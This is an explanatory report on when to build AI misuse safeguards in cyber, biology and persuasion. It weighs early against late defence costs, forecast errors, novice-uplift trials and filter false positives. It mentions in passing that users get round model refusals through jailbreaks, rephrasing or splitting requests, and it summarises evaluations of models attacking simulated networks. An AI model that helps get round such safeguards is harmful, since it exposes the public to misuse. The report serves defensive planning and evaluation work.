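# Preparing for AI misuse when forecasts are wrong: the costs of too much and too little defence in cyber, biology and persuasion

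## What has to be decided, and the two ways to get it wrong

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to deliberately cause harm with artificial intelligence (AI). Some safeguards are built into an AI model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Some are added around the model, such as identity checks on account holders. Others are out in the world and may involve no AI at all, such as software patches or the screening of orders by firms that make synthetic DNA. AI developers, governments and research funders have to choose which safeguards to build, how strict to make them and when to have them ready, before anyone knows how soon AI will become dangerous in cyberattack, biology or persuasion.

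Decision-makers can over-prepare, with a safeguard that is earlier, broader or costlier than the danger turns out to warrant, or under-prepare, with no working safeguard when the dangerous capability is available to people who would misuse it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written for policymakers. Early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

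*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), counts as misuse only cases where a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. An AI that overloads a power line by mistake, or that works against its own developer, raises different problems with different remedies.

### One safeguard in each domain

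The typical safeguard against cyberattacks is a filter on help with exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. OpenAI trains its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. It also runs a classifier, a small AI system that flags dangerous requests or answers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that look high-risk go to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

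The Chinese company Moonshot AI intervened earlier in the process by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (October 2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. That is a modest cut, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. But Moonshot had a reason to change the model itself, because it planned to publish the weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own machines. Once those files spread, a developer can do little to monitor users or update a filter.

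In biology, the corresponding safeguard is a limit on help with virology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that its systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to change how easily it spreads and how well it evades immunity. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, adds that the company had tightened its newest models' limits on biological research with possible weapons uses.

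Persuasion needs a different safeguard, because a single political post is rarely dangerous. The damage comes from a hidden operator posing as many people, so the safeguard is to detect coordinated fake accounts. In October 2026 the social media platform X suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it tied to three suspected operations involving Iran, Russia and China. Khaama Press' *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts* (2026) reports that X gave no breakdown by country and no detailed evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the suspensions were correct.

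All of these safeguards must deal with dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", who may intend either to fix the flaws or to exploit them. The overlap is just as close in biology. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes both the hope of faster cancer research and the design by AI models of entirely new viruses, which so far infect only bacteria.

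Filters work from the content of a request and not the user's intention, so they block some harmless requests, known as false positives. One remedy is trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users capabilities it withholds from the public. Under OpenAI's scheme, approved security workers get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or check that a patch works, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

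Some specialists use the term "misuse safeguard" more narrowly. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "safeguards" to mean technical interventions by the leading AI developers, which excludes software patching and DNA screening. AISI treats hardening critical infrastructure as another way to achieve the same end. The wider sense suits this decision better, because a government or charity cannot train a company's model to refuse but can pay to fix a hospital's software.

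### Uplift and the crossing date

Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means already open to them. An AI that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, tells developers to estimate how far a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources". The draft adds that for many harms, attackers are limited by more than knowledge. An attack may also take equipment, materials and a means of distribution, and controls on physical materials may limit the risk more than anything inside the model.

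Researchers find uplift hard to measure for the same reason. A test score shows what the AI can do by itself, but the question is what a person can do with it. Language models do better and better on biology tests, yet it remained unclear whether they let novices perform better than they would with the internet alone, according to a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

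The crossing date is the unknown date on which AI in a domain becomes capable enough to make the safeguard necessary. The definition of uplift implies that no single test score marks this date and that events outside any one company can move it. For example, if a freely downloadable model already gives attackers the same help, a filter on another company's model prevents little.

There is no reason to expect the same crossing date in every domain. NIST warns that a model's performance on one task may be poor evidence about its performance on another, even when the tasks look related. The kind of evidence available also differs between domains. In cyber, Bengio and colleagues, whose sources run to December 2025, describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their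 operations. The crossing date has therefore probably passed for some cyber safeguards, although Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Biology looks different. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, which leaves open whether the models could actually do so. "We don't know exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance", Sella Nevo, who directs the AI security centre at the research organisation RAND, told the Hindustan Times.

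In persuasion, Bengio and colleagues found AI-written text as effective as human writing in experiments, but little sign of widespread use for manipulation. Later cases are mixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert institute whose social media posts mostly drew few views. Six weeks later OpenAI reported another Russian operation, which it rated at the second-highest level on an impact scale because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it in public. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* shows that much of this second operation was old-fashioned deception, with operators recruiting local staff in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The campaign did more harm than the earlier one, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from AI.

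### Why the choice comes before the evidence

An uncertain crossing date matters mainly because safeguards take time to build. If developers could build them overnight, they could wait for the first clear sign of danger and then act. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company delayed wide access to its Mythos model by four months from the planned date of February 2026 to build protections. Building them, from first design to working safeguard, presumably took longer, since the four months cover only the delay.

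Once a safeguard is built, someone also has to find out whether it works. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards in biology are effective or to compare them between companies.

So planning has to start from a forecast. Shah and colleagues propose that developers set a threshold of dangerous capability, forecast when a model will reach it, and prepare their defences on a matching schedule. NIST recommends that developers estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it, by comparing it with similar models, and plan to change course if the risk grows before the safeguards are ready. In 2025 Anthropic publicly warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stricter tier of protection, and it later switched that tier on, according to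 *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A warning one model ahead helps with preparing a filter, but it is much less useful for work that takes years, such as replacing old software in water plants. That work needs longer-range forecasts, which have been wrong in the past.

### Early cost and late cost

A town considering a flood wall faces the same problem in simpler form. Its engineers believe the river will eventually start to overtop its banks, but they cannot name the year, and the wall takes two years to build. The crossing date is the day the river becomes dangerous. Early cost is the cost of each month the wall stands before that day, including loan interest, upkeep and the trade that riverside shops lose behind it. Late cost is the cost of each month after that day without a wall.

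Some invented numbers show how the two work. Suppose that the early cost is £50,000 a month and the late cost £400,000 a month. If the town finishes the wall ten months before the crossing date, it loses 10 × £50,000 = £500,000. If it finishes ten months after, it loses 10 × £400,000 = £4 million. In general, with R for the month in which the wall is ready and C for the crossing date:

- loss = early cost × (C − R), if the wall is ready first;
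- loss = late cost × (R − C), if the danger comes first.

The late cost is an average over the unprotected months. Most of those months pass without a flood, but a disaster comes in one of them. The same is true of AI misuse, so a few quiet months after the crossing date are weak evidence that the danger was imaginary.

Unlike a river, people trying to misuse AI look for gaps in the defences. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. A safeguard that worked at launch may therefore stop working, and the harm from defending too late would then resume.

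### Four outcomes, and who pays

At any moment the safeguard is either ready or not, and the danger has either arrived or not. In the flood example, the same townspeople pay for the wall and suffer the flood. With AI, the burden of the safeguard and the harm from the danger fall on different people.

| | Danger has not arrived | Danger has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard ready** | Over-preparing. Users lose time to false positives, and defenders lose tools they need. The developer pays for staff and loses customers. | The safeguard does its job. The developer pays for upkeep and users still meet some false positives. The public suffers only the attacks that get through. |
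| **Safeguard not ready** | No loss yet. Users and defenders work freely, and the developer saves money. | Under-preparing. The public suffers the harm, and defenders such as hospital security teams have to repair it. The developer may lose its reputation. |

The table is simplified because it covers only when a defence is ready. A filter introduced in the right month is still over-preparation if it blocks half of all ordinary virology, because it is broader than the danger warrants. The table also doesn't separate good judgement from luck, since either can lead to the cell with no loss.

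When the decision is wrong, most of the consequences fall on people who did not make it. Over-preparing mainly burdens users and defenders, while under-preparing mainly harms the public. A security researcher whose requests go to a weaker model had no part in setting the classifier, and the patients of a hospital that loses its computers to an attack may never have used the AI product involved.

The costs of too little and too much defence also differ in how visible they are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study of planning for advanced AI in general, observe that people can easily trace harm to a lack of preparation, whereas the costs of excessive caution are diffuse and slow to appear. For example, nobody can count the research projects that a rule discouraged. Decision-makers who want to avoid blame therefore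 have a motive to over-prepare for disasters that would make headlines. Commercial pressure creates the opposite motive, because weak safeguards bring immediate savings and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Three kinds of decider

Developers decide which requests to refuse, which users to vet and how many engineers work on the filters. They also control the release date, so only they can hold back wide access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Doing so can limit what the model adds to the harm from late defence while the company finishes the safeguard, but would-be users have to wait. A company can do this only with its own models, and only until it publishes the weights.

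Governments set rules and spend public money. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering software flaws. The UK government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. Rules reach companies that would never have restrained themselves, but they also bind companies that pose little danger. Sarma and colleagues point out that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups.

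Funders, meaning charitable foundations and public research agencies, award grants but cannot block a request or punish a company. They can pay for things the market undersupplies, such as independent tests of models or better methods for spotting fake accounts. One example AISI mentions is the AI Cyber Challenge, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. When a funder backs the wrong project, the applicants it turned away and the people their work would have helped bear most of the loss.

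These roles overlap. OpenAI, for example, acted as a funder when it pledged $10 million in credits for its models to teams that defend software. The roles also affect one another. The faster public money gets old software patched, the less security depends on a filter that an attacker may get around.

The decision-maker first has to judge how wrong each domain's forecast may be, then estimate the losses from introducing a safeguard too early and from not having it in place when the danger arrives. They use these estimates to set a rule for when to act, which is safer to follow if they can reverse early commitments. They then divide a limited budget among the three domains and later check which mistake they made.

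## Estimating how far each domain's forecast may be off

A planner needs to know how wrong a forecast could be, as well as the date it gives. Two forecasters may both put the crossing date in March 2029, but one would be very surprised by any date outside 2029, while the other thinks 2027 and 2035 quite possible. Their plans should look different, so a planner should replace the single date with a range. Past forecasts help to set the width of that range because they show how far off people have been before.

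Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys of AI researchers, one year apart, in which the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. How a survey frames the question can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years. The surveys cover AI in general, not misuse, but they suggest that a range of two or three years around an expert's best guess is probably too narrow.

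It helps to split the crossing date into two parts:

crossing date = date on which AI reaches a chosen test score + delay before that score means real help for attackers

A date error is a mistake about when AI reaches the score. A conversion error is a mistake about the delay between the score and the harm, which could last for years if something other than knowledge holds attackers back. A measurement error is a mistake about the test itself, which may track a skill attackers don't need or miss one they do. Errors can also cancel out. A forecaster who expects the score too late, and the harm too soon after it, may get the crossing date about right by luck, but has no reason to expect the same luck next time.

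### Cyber: two trends, both too slow

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI measures progress in hacking with a time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete 80% of the time. AISI calculates this from the model's success rates on self-contained tasks, in each of which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

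Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so AISI sums up the pace as a doubling time. In November 2025 it estimated eight months, a figure the UK government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. It then tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did far better than either trend implied. AISI does not know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

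To see how these revisions affect a forecast date, suppose that in September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, a planner wanted to know when a model would reach an eight-hour horizon. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings.

- With a doubling time of 8 months, the wait is 4.9 × 8 ≈ 39 months, which gives December 2028.
- With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the wait is 4.9 × 4.7 ≈ 23 months, which gives August 2027.

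By May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The eight-hour horizon therefore arrived, by this rough estimate, at least 31 months earlier than the older trend implied and at least 15 months earlier than the newer one did. AISI made neither forecast, and it warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. The forecasts also start from a single model, and the arrival date rests on only six tasks. Even so, the estimated error is more than a year for forecasts made only two or three years ahead.

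The usual statistical checks would not have warned the planner. When AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, yet the next two models fell well outside the trend. Because this check only tests how much the estimate depends on data already collected, it cannot show how different the next model will be. That is why the width of a range is better based on past misses.

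The forecast also depends on the starting year. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A planner could defend either rate, but over two years the slower one gives a roughly fivefold increase and the faster one an eighteenfold increase.

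AISI's tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which solve nearly all of the long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens.

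Other features of the tests make them likely to overstate what models could do in a real attack. AISI also runs two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack over many steps. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the networks are small and undefended, and the exercise starts after the attacker has already got in. Real companies have security staff and software that react to intruders, and an attacker has to break in first. Success on a range therefore shows that a model can carry out a long plan, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could successfully attack a bank. AISI states that its results do not show how these skills would work against defended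 systems, and it is now adding active defences to its tests.

A conversion error can be large even when the test is good. In the SaferAI paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk that results. The paper's method calculates the risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

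Suppose, for illustration, that 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims £1 million. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × £1 million = £2 million a year. An AI that triples the success rate raises this to £6 million. An AI that leaves the success rate unchanged but makes attacks easy enough for 100 groups to try raises it to £10 million. A time horizon helps mainly in estimating the chance of success. It is a poor guide to how many people will try, which also depends on access, motive and fear of arrest.

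Conversion errors should at least be noticed sooner in cyber than in the other domains, because cyberattacks are frequent. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage does not change, its builders know to revise it. In biology, the absence of recent attacks with biological weapons puts only an upper limit on the risk.

### Biology: early test scores, disappointing laboratory help

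The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, might affect the risk of an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies introduced certain safeguards.

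| What the experts had to suppose | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's refusals. The other was a law requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Compared with the 1.25% scenario, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. All four figures are expert judgements about events that have not happened, and nobody has tested the safeguards' effect on epidemics.

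The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting, produced the clearest date error in any of the three domains. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but when the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Their forecasts were therefore at least five years out on an ability that participants associated with a fivefold rise in risk. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) also reports that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

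If the score meant what the experts took it to mean, the crossing date for some biology safeguards may have arrived in 2025. That depends on whether a model that passes the test can help a person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

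The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). Some other results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

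AI may still give novices some uplift despite this result. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials.

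The trial also shows how a test score can exceed every forecast while uplift remains unproven. The virology test consists of questions that experts wrote in technical language. In the laboratory, a novice has to know which question to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the work by hand. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and the novices were poorly equipped to spot the errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

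The UK government has stated that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. The trial supports the weaker claim that novices get further with AI, but does not confirm that more of them finish. AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed experts with doctorates on its biology questions, where the experts scored 38%. It adds that knowledge alone does not amount to the support a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

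Forecasters also misjudged the trial, but in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, a more than twofold increase. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. These groups were small, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it is a reason to ask people with a forecasting record as well as specialists.

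The forecasters' revised predictions give a rough measure of the conversion error. After seeing the results, they predicted that if someone repeated the trial in 2030, 11% of the AI group would finish, which is lower than their original forecast for novices using the AI of 2025. By their revised view, AI's help in the laboratory is arriving at least five years later than they had forecast, even though AI reached the test score at least five years earlier than they had forecast. Their estimates of epidemic risk changed much less. The median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, they put the risk at 0.7%.

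The forecasters may now have overcorrected, because a trial always describes models from the past. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint, a paper released before peer review, tested one that was three months old. Some studies of weapons risk are faster. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study of 527 teams of non-specialists that compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Testing before release removes most of the delay, but work on paper or on a screen cannot reveal the practical difficulties that defeated the novices in the laboratory.

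There is also a dispute about whose uplift to measure. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help trained biologists to a dangerous degree before it helps beginners, so novice trials would reveal the danger too late. This is plausible, since trained people can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. On the other hand, they have less to gain from basic advice, and there are far fewer of them. If the post is right, the crossing date could come earlier than novice trials showing little uplift would suggest, and running more or larger trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

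### Persuasion: strong in conversation, faint after ten months

AI has passed the human standard more clearly in persuasion than in laboratory work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions.

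The AI models beat every group, moving opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers, even though the humans had prepared and could win cash bonuses. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

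Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. They also found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. An AI's advantage may therefore shrink in places where people read only short messages. But even an AI that only equals a champion debater would be a concern, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

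The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift. The researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations, which an influence campaign would probably use, would sustain the effect.

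These results don't directly show how AI would affect an election. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 14 minutes of attention, which few voters would give a campaign. The results also measure shifts in agreement with a policy rather than votes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that exposure may matter more than skill, because the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is. How AI persuades people is also uncertain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The paper also reports conflicting findings on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps. A safeguard that looks only for personal targeting might therefore miss the most persuasive conversations.

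Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that AI-made fakes and automated propaganda would overwhelm voters. Bengio and colleagues found little sign of widespread use, and there are at least three possible explanations. The fear may have been premature (a date error). Persuasive AI may do little to change votes (a conversion error). Or researchers may have counted only detected campaigns, and good influence operations go unnoticed (a measurement error). The evidence so far doesn't settle which explanation is right, and each implies a different crossing date.

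The US midterm elections of November 2026 come too late for any of these studies, but they may help to separate the explanations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. We will learn little from the election results alone, because a campaign that used AI and won might have won without it. Campaigns could provide better evidence by randomly assigning voters to hear from an AI or a volunteer, then comparing the two groups' opinions or turnout.

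### Turning past misses into a range

A planner writes down a range by choosing three dates for each domain. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the danger arrives before the 5th percentile date, an even chance that it arrives before the median (50th percentile), and a one-in-twenty chance that it arrives after the 95th percentile date. Murray and colleagues similarly ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval around it. If the planner's ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten crossing dates should fall inside them.

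People's first ranges are usually too narrow, so the next step is to widen them using past misses:

1. Name the safeguard and the danger precisely. "AI becomes dangerous in cyber" has no date that anyone could check.
2. Write down the three dates before looking at the record of past misses.
3. List how much sooner and how much later than forecast past events arrived, keeping the two lists apart.
4. Move the 5th percentile earlier by the size of the "sooner" misses, and the 95th percentile later by the size of the "later" misses.

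The table applies this to a planner writing in January 2027, using invented starting dates. The 15 months for cyber is calculated from AISI's newer trend, and the 60 months for biology is the minimum miss in each direction. The 12 months for cyber is a guess that allows for the difference between undefended test networks and real ones. Persuasion has no comparable dated forecasts to check, so the planner takes the "sooner" miss from cyber and the "later" miss from biology, where the step from ability to harm is also uncertain.

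| Safeguard | First range (5th, 50th, 95th) | Past events came sooner by | Past events came later by | Widened range (5th, 50th, 95th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on help with attacks against defended company networks | Jan 2028, Jan 2029, Jan 2031 | 15 months | 12 months | Oct 2026, Jan 2029, Jan 2032 |
| Limit on virology help for novices | Jan 2033, Jan 2037, Jan 2045 | 60 months | 60 months | Jan 2028, Jan 2037, Jan 2050 |
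| Detection of fake accounts that hold AI conversations with voters | Jul 2027, Jan 2029, Jan 2034 | 15 months | 60 months | Apr 2026, Jan 2029, Jan 2039 |

The cyber range grows from three years to just over five, and the biology range from 12 years to 22. Even a 22-year range is useful, because it shows that the planner may have only one year before the danger becomes even a remote possibility, rather than the six that the first range implied. Which of the three dates to prepare for depends on what would be lost by preparing too early or too late.

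The method is crude, and a careful planner would adjust it. It measures each miss from a single predicted date because the old forecasts did not give ranges. For a forecast that did give one, the fair measure would be how far outside the range the event fell, since using the whole distance would make the new range too wide. Misses also tend to grow with the length of the forecast. A 15-month miss on a two-year forecast is a poor guide to the likely error in a forecast for next spring, and too small an allowance for a 20-year forecast.

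The method also leaves the median unchanged. That is reasonable in biology, where the errors went in both directions. In cyber, both trends gave dates that were too late. This supports moving the median earlier as well as widening the range, but only modestly, because both misses come from the same set of tests and the same two new models.

In two of the rows, the widened 5th percentile falls before January 2027, when the planner is writing, so in each case there is at least a one-in-twenty chance that the danger has already arrived. More forecasting won't settle whether it has, so the planner has to look for signs of it now, in reports of attacks on defended networks and in the accounts that platforms have taken down.

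## Counting the cost of preparing too much

The widened range for when the virology filter will be needed runs from January 2028 to January 2050, with a median of January 2037. If a developer has the filter ready in January 2028 and the danger arrives at the median date, the filter will have run for nine years before anyone needed it. Whether that was a sensible precaution depends partly on the cost of running the filter early for each of those 108 months.

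The cost of preparing too much has six main parts: money and staff, computing, blocked work, delayed releases, defenders left without tools, and trust lost when warnings don't come true. Only the first two appear as spending in a developer's accounts, so a developer that looks only at its own budget will underestimate the total.

### Staff, computing and privacy

Anthropic took several weeks to revise the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted requests, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Before the model's launch, outside testers had also spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. If a developer keeps 20 people on such work, at a hypothetical £25,000 a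 month each, it pays £500,000 a month.

Computing costs grow with the number of users, because a classifier has to read harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Suppose that answering requests costs £40 million a month and that classifiers add 2%, or £800,000. Staff and classifier computing together then cost £1.3 million a month, or about £140 million over the nine years.

Monitoring users also reduces their privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all business customers' requests and answers for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. After customers objected, the company worked with more than 100 of them on a system that leaves the data in storage the customers control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the newer Fable 5.1 with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Any monetary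 value assigned to lost privacy would be a guess, but leaving it out of the total treats the loss as zero.

### A formula for blocked work

The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that a filter blocks. In any month:

cost of blocked work = benign requests × false positive rate × value lost per block

Suppose a developer receives a million benign biology requests a month and its filter blocks 5% of them. If each block costs the user £2 in time spent rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere, the total cost to users is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × £2 = £100,000 a month.

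The formula's inputs are hard to measure. A developer's logs undercount benign requests, because people who have been blocked several times stop asking. If a fifth of the biologists stop using the product, the calculated cost falls by a fifth, even though the true cost has probably risen.

The false positive rate depends on how strict the filter is. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes tests of a filter for language models used in scientific research. One setting caught 60% of harmful requests and blocked 6.7% of harmless ones. A stricter setting resisted jailbreaks better but produced more false positives. Because harmful requests are rare, most blocks are mistakes even when the false positive rate is low. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the filter catches them all, a 5% false positive rate still gives about 500 harmless blocks for each harmful one. That drawback may be worth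 accepting to prevent an epidemic.

The value lost per block depends on what the user gets instead. Someone who gets a slightly worse answer from another model loses little, while someone whose software agent stops halfway through a long task may lose a day. An average can therefore mislead, because a few blocks may account for most of the loss.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It restricted Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations. Classifiers on Fable 5 looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

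Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that this was still enough because it worried that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, they did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test falls short of showing that the model could do this.

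Anthropic decided to block almost all biology questions. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic later wrote that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for "weeks or months" while it refined the filter.

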